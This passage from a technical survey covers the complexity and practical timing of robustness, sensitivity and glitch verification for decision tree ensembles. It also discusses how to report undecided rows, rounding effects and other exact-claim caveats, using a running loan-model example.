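Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for stumps, which have depth one rather than three. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly k. Each number gets a binary feature and a stump that adds the number to the score if the feature is 1. Another stump tests the protected feature and adds −k + 0.5 if it is 1 and −k − 0.5 if it is 0.

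Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6. For k = 9, ticking 3 and 6 gives a total of −0.5 or +0.5, depending on the protected box, so the model is sensitive to that box. For k = 10, no choice of numbers adds up to 10, so the protected box never changes a decision, even though it still changes every total by one point. A checker has to search the combinations of the other boxes to find this out.

Stumps were easy to check under L∞ and L0 for a given row, so a question about all rows can be hard even when the same question about each row is easy. As with knapsack, the difficulty depends on the numbers having many digits. For a majority vote of stumps, a checker can answer the question in polynomial time by tabulating the vote totals that the shared features can produce. Varshney and colleagues also show that sum-ensembles of stumps are easy to check if only a few features lie outside F, since a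 checker can then try every combination of those features' intervals.

### Finding sensitive pairs in trained models

Two rows can get different labels even when their scores are almost equal, so Ahmad and colleagues also require a minimum confidence. Gradient boosting programs usually turn a total score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sensitive pair must have one probability of at least 0.5 + p and one of at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.15, one total score must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62.

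Their program, SensPB, describes both rows with yes/no variables, one for each threshold and each tree node. It forces the two rows to agree on the features outside F, then passes the problem to a solver for weighted sums of yes/no variables. The weights must be whole numbers, so the program rounds the leaf scores in the direction that makes a pair easier to find. An answer of "not sensitive" is therefore always correct, but a reported pair may miss the required totals slightly. At the precision used in the experiments, the error was at most about 0.1, which is too small to give the two rows the same label.

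SensPB took about 8 seconds per feature on a model with 80 trees of depth four, compared with 106 seconds for a more general logic solver. On a model with 100 trees of depth eight, some features took 130 seconds and others exceeded the one-hour limit. Varshney and colleagues' later program, SViM, uses mixed-integer programming and handles models with up to 800 trees of depth eight.

The pairs that such searches find may be useless as evidence. Varshney and colleagues show two images that a digit classifier labels 3 and 8, but both are meaningless blobs. In a loan table, the equivalent would be a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. To avoid such pairs, the researchers favour rows whose individual values are common in the data. This wouldn't exclude the 19-year-old, because both values are common separately. They also exclude regions that contain little data, which can rule out unlikely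 combinations. With these methods, the search found a readable 3 that the model labels 8 after a change to 20 pixels.

Restricting the search also weakens a negative answer. When the full search finds no pair, marital status does not decide the loan for any row, real or imaginary, but a restricted search can establish this only for the rows it covered.

### Glitches

A loan model should be sensitive to income, so sensitivity alone is no fault there. A more suspicious pattern is a decision that flips and then flips back as income rises. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch as three rows x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in feature i, with x in the middle, where the output f falls and then rises, or rises and then falls. Its magnitude is

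min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ),

the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer rows.

Trees F and G from the discussion of large-spread ensembles produce one. F approves incomes up to 40 and G approves incomes above 42. If the lender adds their ±1 scores and a constant of 1, the total is +1 at an income of 40, −1 at 41 and +1 just above 42. Both jumps are 2 and the outer rows are just over 2 apart, so the magnitude is about 1. (Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands would make it 0.001, so magnitudes are comparable only after scaling.)

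A monotone model can't have glitches. Any glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle row's value. Chandra and colleagues state that these thresholds belong to different trees, but their proof doesn't establish this, and a single tree that outputs "deny" only for incomes between 40 and 42 is a counterexample.

Deciding whether a sum-ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth four. The proof adds a control feature r and gives each clause of a 3-SAT formula two trees, one active when r is low and the other when r is high. Neither is active in between, so as r rises, the total goes from the number of true clauses to 0 and back. The drop can equal the total number of clauses only if one assignment makes them all true. Because the drop equals the number of true clauses, reducing from MAX-2-SAT instead shows that the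 problem is hard even at depth three. For stumps, glitches are easy to find, because the other features add the same amount to all three scores being compared.

Chandra and colleagues searched 15 trained models for glitches in which the label also flips and flips back. Every model had at least one feature with a glitch of magnitude above 0.001, and in a bankruptcy model with 200 trees all 16 features had one. With features scaled from 0 to 1, however, a threshold of 0.001 is low enough to include a gentle dip across the whole range of a feature, and such a dip may be correct for a feature like age. The largest magnitudes the search found ranged from 0.001 to 2.66, and on five models it ran out of time before confirming that it had found the largest.

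Glitches were much rarer than ordinary evasions near real data. A robustness checker searched the neighbourhoods of 800 test rows for one diabetes model and found 352 evasions. In 349 of these, nearby training rows already had both labels, so a label change was to be expected. The same neighbourhoods contained 15 glitches.

In a breast cancer model, raising one measure of cell shape from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539 moved the predicted probability of malignancy from 0.80 to 0.29 and back up to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. But the published example lists a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error can't be negative, so the example as printed can't describe a real patient. A realistic value might still reach the same leaves.

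### Counting and the class #P

Finding a single sensitive pair or evasion does not show whether such cases are one in a billion or one in three. Determining that requires counting them. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to count the certificates that pass the check instead of deciding whether one does. For 3-SAT, this means counting the assignments that satisfy the formula. A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and every problem in #P reduces to it.

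Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count above zero means "yes". It can also be much harder. A formula in DNF is easy to satisfy, because making one term true is enough, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

For a single tree, counting is easy because the leaf boxes don't overlap. The tree from the section on single trees rejects (3, 5). If both features take whole values from 1 to 10, an L∞ radius of 3 allows x1 from 1 to 6 and x2 from 2 to 8, which gives 42 rows. The leaf that accepts x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 3 contains two of them, and the other accepting leaf contains none. So 2/42 of the permitted rows, just under 5%, are evasions. For continuous features, the same calculation uses volumes instead of counts.

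*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* studies a problem called Count Completions. Given a row and a set of fixed features, it asks what share of the ways to fill in the other features leaves the prediction unchanged. This takes polynomial time for one tree but is #P-complete for ensembles, even if every tree has constant size. A random forest can reproduce a DNF formula, so counting the rows it accepts means counting the formula's satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete.

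Counting is #W[1]-complete when the number of trees is the parameter, so it is as hard as counting the cliques of a given size in a network. It still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, because the boxes of a product tree don't overlap, so their sizes can be added. Counting remains hard when the trees are stumps, because a weighted vote of stumps on yes/no features is a linear model, for which counting is #P-complete.

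These results concern exact counts, but random sampling is enough for a rough estimate. By a standard bound, about 18,500 random rows are enough to estimate the share of evasions to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many trees the model has. Sampling fails when evasions are very rare. If one row in a billion evades, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain none.

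### Counting sensitive regions with decision diagrams

The thresholds of an ensemble divide the possible rows into cells, and all the rows in a cell get the same score. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the sensitive cells. A cell is sensitive if another cell matches it on every unprotected feature, lies at most d thresholds away, and has a score that differs by more than G. In the paper's example, two features with two thresholds each give nine cells. With d = 1 and G = 80, two cells are sensitive, because their scores are −15 and 70 and a single threshold on the protected feature separates them. The definition doesn't require the two cells to have different labels, so a change in score from 70 to 155 would also count.

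Their program, XCount, stores trees as algebraic decision diagrams. These are graphs that test yes/no variables in a fixed order, share identical branches and end in numbers. Once a diagram is built, a program can add it to another or count the cases that reach a given number without listing them. A diagram of a whole ensemble is often too large to build, so XCount divides the work:

1. It lists the pairs of settings of the protected feature that are at most d thresholds apart. For a feature with 20 thresholds and d = 1, there are 20 pairs.
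2. For each pair, it makes two copies of the ensemble with the feature fixed at the two settings, and deletes the branches that no row can then reach.
3. It subtracts the copies tree by tree, adds up the differences, and marks the cells where the result exceeds G.
4. It combines the results for all the pairs. A cell can appear in several of them, so XCount keeps a random sample of cells without duplicates and estimates the total from that.

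The estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Naik and colleagues set ε and δ to 0.1 and tested 3,194 combinations of a model and a protected feature, using ten datasets and ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from three to six. They limited each run to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

| Method | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact counter for logical formulas | 721 |
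| ApproxMC, an approximate counter for logical formulas | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved about twice as many cases as the next best method, but fewer than half of the total. Its success rate fell below 50% for ensembles with more than 400 thresholds. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth six can have up to 6,300 thresholds.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Sampling could also check this limit. If the true share is 1%, sampling about 90,000 random cells gives the same accuracy as XCount's settings, and testing a cell for d = 1 takes at most two further evaluations. XCount has an advantage when the share is far below 1%.

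A more serious problem is that such a rule counts cells rather than applicants. A narrow band of incomes counts as much as a wide one, and most combinations of intervals contain no applicants. A model that is sensitive on 1% of cells could be sensitive for none of its real applicants, or for a third of them.

### Matching the question to the claim

| Claim | Question | One tree | Sum-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
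| Marital status alone wouldn't change this applicant's decision | Evasion with one free feature | polynomial | polynomial |
| Marital status alone wouldn't change anyone's decision | Sensitivity | polynomial | NP-complete |
| The score never dips sharply and recovers as one measurement rises | Glitches | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Exactly 95% of the rows within the radius keep their label | Counting | polynomial | #P-complete |

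Checking a claim that a model is fair to everyone requires the second question, and two rows are enough to disprove the claim. But passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. A lender can pass by deleting the marital status column, even if the model then relies on other columns that indicate marital status, such as the number of dependants. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of fairness is one of many competing ones.

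Reliability claims are usually about columns that should affect the score, so the absence of large glitches is a better test if the score should move in only one direction as the column's value rises.

The lender can estimate how many of its own applicants are affected without solving any of the hard problems. It can switch the marital status of 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and run the model again. If no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of applicants from the same population would get a different decision.

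## How long exact checks take on trained ensembles

Exact checks on trained ensembles usually finish, although the problem is NP-hard. In published tests, the time per row ranges from about a hundredth of a second to more than an hour and rises steeply with model size.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed exact L∞ checks on six datasets, including data on credit applications, incomes and suspected fraud. They compared eight training methods, some ordinary and some designed for robustness, and checked every model with SCIP, an open-source optimisation solver, on one processor core. Checking a whole test set of at most about 2,000 rows took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds.

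These times leave out some of the hardest cases. Each method had 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and checking together, and two of the eight did not finish on the three largest datasets. The paper doesn't give the share of rows that the solver left undecided.

The radii were also small. Gerlach and colleagues looked for the radius at which an attacker could flip about 10% of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions, which was 0.0033 on the income data and 0.00015 on the fraud data. Even so, when they tuned new forests on the fraud data, the median forest's accuracy fell from 77% without an attack to 10% under attack at that radius.

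Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, ran larger tests on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features. They tried to find evasions for 10,000 rows per model, with a limit of one minute per row and six hours in total. The two methods were an exact mixed-integer program, run on the commercial solver Gurobi, and Veritas, which searches the graph of compatible leaves and uses estimates to decide which to try first.

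| Model | Exact program, 10,000 rows | Veritas, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 7.7 minutes to 3.7 hours | 6.4 seconds to 12 minutes |
| Random forests | 2.7 hours to more than 6 hours | 1.1 minutes to 3 hours |

The two columns cover different tasks. The exact program computed r*, while Veritas only searched for an evasion within a fixed radius. Cascioli and colleagues describe Veritas as approximate.

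Each row that the exact program left undecided used its full one-minute limit, so the running time bounds the number of such rows. The slowest run on boosted trees took 3.7 hours and so left at most 222 rows undecided, or about 2%. The fastest left at most seven. For random forests, the program reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets before trying every row, so the share of undecided rows is unknown. The undecided share can be large, as Calzavara and colleagues found with an ordinary boosted Webspam model.

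Exact checks can also answer some questions about all inputs in a practical amount of time. Chandra and colleagues completed most of their glitch searches within about 1.5 hours, on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees and depths of up to eight. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used a logic solver to check models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. For each of four properties, including that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, the solver either proved that the property held everywhere or produced a counterexample. These models had only four features, and exact checking takes polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. Kumar notes that the solver always terminates, but this doesn't limit how long it takes.

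### How a mixed-integer program encodes an ensemble

The encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues has a yes/no variable for each distinct test and another variable for each leaf. The lender's original model has four tests (income ≤ 40, income ≤ 42, debt ≤ 10 and debt ≤ 30) and seven leaves. Linear constraints make the tests consistent, so that an income of at most 40 is also at most 42. They also select one leaf per tree, require that leaf to agree with the tests on its path, and require the total score to have the opposite sign. The solver minimises the distance from the original row. If the yes/no variables could take fractional values, this would be an ordinary linear program, solvable in polynomial time, but a row could then "half pass" a test and collect half the score of each leaf below it. The solver starts with this relaxed program, picks a test with a fractional value in the solution,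 and splits the problem in two, one part with the test true and the other with it false. It solves the relaxed program for each part, discards any part whose minimum distance is no smaller than that of an evasion it has already found, and splits the rest again. Each round of splitting can double the number of parts, so the search can grow exponentially.

### The 2019 measurements

Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost models on nine datasets, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1, and computed both the exact r* under L∞ and bounds on it. They used 500 rows per dataset, but only 50 where the exact solver was slow. The table shows the average distances and times per row for seven of the ordinary models.

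| Dataset | Trees | Depth | Features | Exact time | Certified lower bound | r* | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 8 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 8 | 22 | 4.64 s | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 784 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Webspam | 100 | 8 | 254 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |
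| Covtype (seven classes) | 80 | 8 | 54 | 355 s | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 28 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |

Exact checks on 10,000 inputs, run one after another, would take 472 days for the HIGGS model and two minutes for the breast-cancer model.

The lower bounds come from the multi-level clique method, which took 1.29 seconds per row on HIGGS. Across all nine ordinary models, they were between 0.66 and 1.00 times r*. The attack, which uses only the model's output labels, was much less accurate. Its average distance was about twice r* on covtype and about 36 times r* on Webspam. A lender that relied on this attack alone would have greatly overestimated its model's robustness.

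Attacks designed for trees do better. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from a row that already evades the model and repeatedly changes the leaf reached in one tree, keeping the change that brings the row closest to the original. On the same nine models, its average distance was 1.00 to 2.15 times r*, and its average time per row was at most 0.4 seconds. For covtype, it found evasions at an average distance of 0.032. Together with the lower bound of 0.022, this gives the average r* to within a factor of about 1.5 after a few seconds per row, without an exact solver.

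Such a bracket may be much wider for individual rows, and heuristics don't always work this well. In preliminary tests, Gerlach and colleagues got inconsistent results from a heuristic by Zhang and colleagues and used the exact solver instead.

Zhang and colleagues also timed the exact solver again, with 20 threads. HIGGS took 52 minutes per row and covtype took 10 minutes, both within a factor of two of the earlier times. Their average r* for HIGGS was 0.004, compared with 0.0028 in 2019. Both averages come from samples of 50 rows, which is too few to estimate the average precisely for a model like this.

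### What makes a check slow

Gerlach and colleagues tested random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from three to nine and a limit of 12 hours per run. Using a tenth of the trees made the search for a suitable radius between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. They conclude that the time grows exponentially, although they also allow for "some large polynomial" in their results section. If the time grew as a power of the number of trees, a thousandfold speedup would correspond to cubic growth, and five sizes are too few to distinguish that from exponential growth.

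When a search has to stop early, its answer can be less precise for larger models. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced Veritas and reported that the gap between its upper and lower bounds widened as the number or depth of trees increased.

The MNIST model with 1,000 trees was about 180 times faster to check than the HIGGS model with 300. The MNIST trees are shallower, and their tests are spread over far more features. Each tree has a depth of four and so at most 15 splits, which gives an average of at most 19 thresholds per pixel. The HIGGS trees have up to 255 splits each on only 28 features, or an average of up to 2,700 thresholds per feature, so more trees can conflict over the same feature. But the number of thresholds per feature doesn't explain every difference. The Webspam model took ten times as long to check as the ijcnn1 model, even though it can have only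 100 thresholds per feature, compared with about 700 for ijcnn1.

A larger radius covers more thresholds, so robust training can make r* slower to compute by moving the nearest evasion further away. On the ten-digit MNIST task, Chen and colleagues found an average r* of 0.011 for the ordinary model and 0.264 for the robust one, and the time to compute it exactly rose from 367 to 615 seconds.

Across all nine datasets the pattern is weaker, with the robust models slower to check on four in the 2019 tests and on six in the 2020 tests. For HIGGS, the slower model differs between the two sets of tests. When Gerlach and colleagues held the radius fixed, random forests trained with two robust methods took about as long to check as ordinary forests.

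**Boosting or averaging.** Neither kind of ensemble was consistently faster to check. In the tests by Gerlach and colleagues, random forests typically took about ten times as long as boosted trees. Cascioli and colleagues found a larger difference on covtype, where the exact program took 7.7 minutes for boosted trees and 5.6 hours for a forest. Both groups tuned the two kinds of model separately, so size and depth could account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite under L2 on MNIST, where a forest took 4.6 seconds per row and a boosted model took 32.5 seconds.

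For stumps, r* is easy to compute in L∞ and NP-hard in L2, but on deeper trained ensembles the exact solver was often faster in L2. Zhang and colleagues report 32.5 seconds per row for L2 and 375 seconds for L∞ on the ordinary MNIST model. On Fashion-MNIST, L2 took 49 seconds and L∞ took 15 minutes. This is probably because all changes share one budget under L2, so the solver can discard more combinations early.

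### Do trained ensembles resemble the hard instances?

The trees in a trained ensemble conflict over shared features, and the hardness proofs rely mainly on such conflicts. But the measurements suggest that these conflicts are much easier to resolve than those in an ensemble built from a hard formula.

One piece of evidence is how little time the exponential part of the search seems to take. Chen and colleagues also timed the relaxed linear program, in which tests can take fractional values and no splitting is necessary. On HIGGS it took 50 minutes, compared with 68 minutes for the exact answer. Across the nine ordinary models, the exact program took only 1.1 to 2.4 times as long as the relaxed one. So most of the hour on HIGGS may have gone on the sheer size of the program and not on a search through exponentially many cases. (The relaxed program isn't a useful substitute. Its lower bound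 was never more than about a third of r*, and on HIGGS it was an eighth.)

Examining small groups of trees can also reveal a lot about r*. On the ten-digit MNIST model, the multi-level method merged trees only in pairs, but its lower bound matched r* to the precision reported. In the ensemble built from a 3-SAT formula, by contrast, two or three clauses are easy to satisfy together, and the contradiction in an unsatisfiable formula may appear only when many clauses are combined. Zhang and colleagues' attack, which changes one leaf at a time, came close to r* on average, but unless P = NP, no fast attack can guarantee a result within any constant factor of r* on the 3-SAT ensembles with a distant stump.

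Evasions of trained models also tend to change the same features. Cascioli and colleagues generated 10,000 evasions each for an MNIST model and a Webspam model. For each model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions. They used this pattern to speed up the exact program. For each row, the program first lets only the commonly changed features vary, deletes the branches that the fixed features rule out, and searches for up to one second. If it finds no evasion, it runs the full search. This made it 1.6 to 5.5 times faster on boosted trees.

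The shortcut saves time only when an evasion exists. If the row is robust, the first search can't prove it, because an evasion might change one of the features that the program held fixed. The full search is still necessary, so the shortcut doesn't speed up the proofs of robustness that a lender would want to show an auditor.

NP-hardness is a property of the problem across all possible ensembles, so a solver can be fast on every model trained so far and still take exponential time on others. A slow check does not prove that a model is inherently hard, because a different algorithm might check it quickly. The HIGGS timing is for one formulation on one model.

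For the same reason, these tests can't guarantee a time for an untested model. Most report average times, which a few very slow rows can dominate and which give little indication of how long the slowest row took. Times on small models can also be a poor guide to times on larger ones. As Cascioli and colleagues added trees to an MNIST forest, the time Veritas needed rose sharply between 75 and 100 trees.

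All these models also came from ordinary or robust training, with no attempt to make them hard to check. A supplier who wanted to prevent an exact check could take a sum-ensemble and add clause trees built from a hard formula. Timings from normally trained models of the same size would then not predict how long the check would take.

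## What an exact robustness claim about a tabular model can say

After running a solver on a test set, the lender may have the exact r* for some rows, only a lower or an upper bound for others, and no answer for the rest. Each kind of result supports a different claim, and an outsider can recheck some claims much more easily than others.

### Evidence that an outsider can recheck

| Result | What it establishes | Evidence | Work needed to recheck it |
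|---|---|---|---|
| Attack upper bound | r* is at most this distance | the altered row | one run of the model |
| Certified lower bound | no evasion lies within this radius | a proof that covers every permitted row | depends on the length of the proof |
| Exact r* | both of the above, at the same distance | the altered row and the proof | both of the above |
| Undecided | only that this solver did not finish in this time | the solver's log | another run of the solver |

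Running the model on an altered row also helps to find faulty checkers. *DelBugV* (2023), a paper on debugging neural network verifiers, uses this test when two verifiers disagree. One of them must have reported an evasion. If the model's label doesn't change on that input, the verifier that reported it is wrong, and if the label does change, the other verifier is wrong. The test can't expose an error when both verifiers wrongly output "robust".

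A proof of robustness can be a list of cuts. For the row (5, 5) and Trees U, V and W from the section on cliques, at an L∞ radius of 2.5, the fast check gave +7, so it couldn't prove robustness. We can instead cut the permitted square at x1 = 6 and run the fast check on each part. The trees' best scores are −5, +2 and +2 for x1 ≤ 6, and +3, −1 and −3 for x1 > 6. Both totals are −1, so the row is robust. An auditor can confirm this with two fast checks, without knowing how the solver found the cut.

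Researchers have built tools of this kind for neural networks. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the verifier outputs a tree of cases, and a much simpler program checks each one. If rounding errors have led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the check fails, which alerts the user. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of cases can be exponential in the number of neurons, so the proofs can be very long. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues shortened such proofs by 37% to 82% by removing unneeded facts. But no method can make every proof short, for neural networks or for tree ensembles, unless NP = coNP.

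The auditor still has to trust the program that checks the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the proof checker for Marabou, a widely used neural network verifier, itself uses rounded arithmetic. For a model with a fast exact robustness check, such as a large-spread vote, the auditor can skip the proof and repeat the whole check.

### Rows that run out of time

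Suppose the lender checks 500 rows at one radius, and the model classifies all of them correctly. The solver proves 380 robust, finds evasions for 70 and runs out of time on 50. Robust accuracy, the share of rows that are both correctly classified and robust, is therefore between 76% and 86%. The figure that the lender publishes depends on what it does with the 50 undecided rows:

| Treatment of the undecided rows | Calculation | Published figure |
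|---|---|---|
| Count them as not robust | 380/500 | at least 76% |
| Give both extremes | 380/500 and 430/500 | 76% to 86% |
| Drop them | 380/450 | 84% |
| Count them as robust | 430/500 | 86% |

The first two are correct. The last one presents the best possible case as a finding. Dropping the undecided rows assumes that they are robust as often as the others, which there is no reason to expect because they aren't a random sample. A crude bound often proves robustness at once when r* is far above the radius, and an attack usually succeeds quickly when r* is far below it. The remaining rows are therefore likely to be the close cases, and all 50 could be vulnerable.

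Dropping undecided rows can also raise a lender's published figure when the lender stops the checks early. Suppose a limit of one second leaves 300 rows proven robust, 20 evaded and 180 undecided. The model is the same, but the published figure rises from 84% to 300/320, or 94%. The range of possible values for the robust share of all 500 rows widens to between 60% and 96%, because fewer rows have been decided.

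*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* gives no robustness estimate for the ordinary model on Webspam against an attacker who could change a few features. The solver had a limit of 10 seconds per row and left more than 90% of the rows undecided.

More time helps only up to a point. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* ran SILVA, an exact L∞ checker, on an ordinary forest and about 4,200 images of digits:

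| Limit per row | Undecided rows |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 434 |
| 1 minute | 190 |
| 2 minutes | 168 |
| 3 minutes | 166 |
| 10 minutes | 166 |

At the two-minute limit, the undecided rows took up about 90% of the total running time. With 10 minutes per row, reducing the memory limit from 100 GB to 4 GB raised the number of undecided rows from 168 to 342. A published result should therefore state the time and memory limits.

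Running a fast attack is often a better use of time than extending the time limit. If the attack finds evasions for 20 of the lender's 50 undecided rows, the range narrows to 76–82%. Only further proofs can raise the lower figure.

All these ranges describe the 500 rows. If the lender drew them at random and wants to make a claim about all its applicants, it must also allow for sampling error, which widens the range to roughly 72% to 89%.

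Rows can disappear from the total for other reasons. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares neural networks with kernel machines, another kind of classifier, on three tables. Its attack marks some rows as infeasible because they break rules inferred from the data, and the paper gives accuracies only for the remaining rows. The paper discloses this, but a reader also needs to know how many rows remain. An accuracy of 80% on 300 of 500 rows is compatible with anything from 48% to 88% on all 500.

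### What "exact" is relative to

A checker's exact answer applies only to the question it was given. The table lists the choices that define this question, and most of its examples use the lender's original three trees and the applicant with income 36 and debt 13.

| Choice | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|
| Norm | r* is 4 in L∞ and 6 in L1 |
| Radius | the row is robust in L∞ at 3.5 but not at 5 |
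| Scaling | 2% of the income range is $4,000 if incomes run from 0 to $200,000, but $40,000 if one customer earns $2 million |
| Encoding | changing one category can count as two changes |
| Permitted changes | if income can't change, no evasion exists at any distance |
| Arithmetic | adding the same leaf scores in a different order can change the label |

A checker's answer can still be valid when the changes it searches differ from those an attacker could make. If it searches all of the attacker's possible changes and some impossible ones, its "robust" answers hold, but some of the evasions it finds may be impossible. If it searches only some of the possible changes, the evasions it finds are real, but a "robust" answer may be wrong.

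Categorical columns can make a robustness check both miss realistic changes and admit impossible rows. A column such as employment type often enters a model as one-hot columns, one yes/no column per category, of which exactly one is 1. Changing the employment type alters two of these columns, so an L0 check with a budget of 1 misses the change, although an applicant would make it by editing a single field. The same check admits rows with two employment types or none. Under L∞, if the splits are at 0.5, a radius below 0.5 rules out every change of category, and a radius just above 0.5 allows all the one-hot columns to change independently. A mixed-integer program can easily exclude the invalid rows by requiring each group of one-hot columns to add up to 1. For L0, the budget should also count each group as one field.

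Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much invalid rows can distort a robustness test. They attacked a boosted model that classifies network traffic, using 1,000 rows with two numerical and two categorical features. A general-purpose attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns. When they forced its results back to valid categories and whole numbers, the share of changed predictions fell to 42.9%.

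Their tool, AURORA, combines the results of several attacks into a score from 0 to 100. With valid attacks, the model scored 65 ("robust") on average and 13 ("not robust") in the worst case. The average is a poor basis for a robustness claim because it includes an attack that failed on every row, while a real attacker would choose the one that changed 89.2% of the predictions. With invalid attacks, the average score rose to 83 ("very robust") because the tool heavily discounts unrealistic evasions. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tested the model with invalid attacks could misjudge it. A score based only on attacks can improve because the attacks got worse, which can't happen with a certified lower bound.

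Even a valid row may be easy for a person to spot as false. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, therefore judge attacks on tables by how far they move a row, how many features they change, and how well the altered row fits the data. A certificate in one norm covers every change within its radius, whether or not the change looks suspicious.

### Rounding in the deployed program

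Many verifiers treat the model as a formula over real numbers, but the deployed program rounds its results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this rounding can invalidate a proof by finding inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of an exact verifier for neural networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls such claims false certificates.

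Trees do less arithmetic than neural networks, but rounding can still affect them. The program may round an input before comparing it with a split's threshold. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a balance of 16,777,217 is rounded to 16,777,216, so it wrongly passes the test "balance ≤ 16,777,216".

Rounding also affects the sum of the leaf scores, which can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a row reaches leaves with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6, and the model approves when the total is above zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding the scores in that order gives about 10⁻¹⁶, so the model approves. Adding them in the order 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.6 gives exactly 0, so the model denies.

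The verifier in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), called VoTE, copies the deployed program's arithmetic. It uses 32-bit numbers and adds the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, to match the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost. The paper notes that other libraries may use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output before adding. A certificate from VoTE might not hold for the same trees in such a library.

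Making only the verifier's arithmetic more precise doesn't help. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) makes this point about neural networks and adds that an attacker can design a network whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs it. A supplier could do the same with trees. For example, if three leaves have scores 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, their 32-bit total is 0 when the program adds them in that order, but 1 when it adds the two large scores first.

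A safety margin can cover the rounding error from any order of addition. For K scores, this error is at most about (K − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 100 trees with scores between −1 and 1, this is about 0.0006. If the original label requires a total of at most zero, the checker can certify a row only when the highest total within the radius is below −0.0006. Few rows should lose their certificate because of this margin. For the supplier's three leaves, the required margin is about 4, so the check would not certify a total of 0 or 1. Majority votes don't need a margin for the count, because computers add small whole numbers exactly.

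### Does NP-hardness protect a model from attackers?

An attacker can succeed with any evasion within the budget, so attackers won't necessarily struggle just because finding the nearest evasion is NP-hard.

On average, the fast attack by Zhang and colleagues found evasions at a distance of about twice r* or less. If the factor were exactly 2 on every row, the attack would miss only the vulnerable rows whose r* is more than half the budget.

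Attackers may not need to see the trees. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) tested an attack that only queries the model, on several models including random forests and two kinds of boosted trees, and reports that it needed three to eight iterations. In the tests by Silva and colleagues, the most successful attack processed all 1,000 rows in 0.17 seconds, against a model with 1,000 boosting rounds and trees of depth six.

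Adding clause trees built from a hard formula wouldn't protect an ordinary model, because most of its existing evasions would still work. The added trees would mainly make it harder for the developer to prove that the model is robust.

### Does NP-hardness rule out exact claims?

An exact claim about an ensemble can be valid even though the general problem is NP-hard, and the lender's 380 proofs are examples. The theorem concerns algorithms that must work on every model and row. A claim that one row is robust, at one radius, in one model, concerns a finite number of cells, so an exact check will eventually establish whether it is true.

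If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out any supplier's promise that its tool will settle every row of every ensemble quickly. But the supplier can say that the tool has settled 450 of these 500 rows, and show the evidence for each.

### Bounds, smaller models and restricted models

A developer with undecided rows can publish the bounds, train a smaller model or train one with a restricted form.

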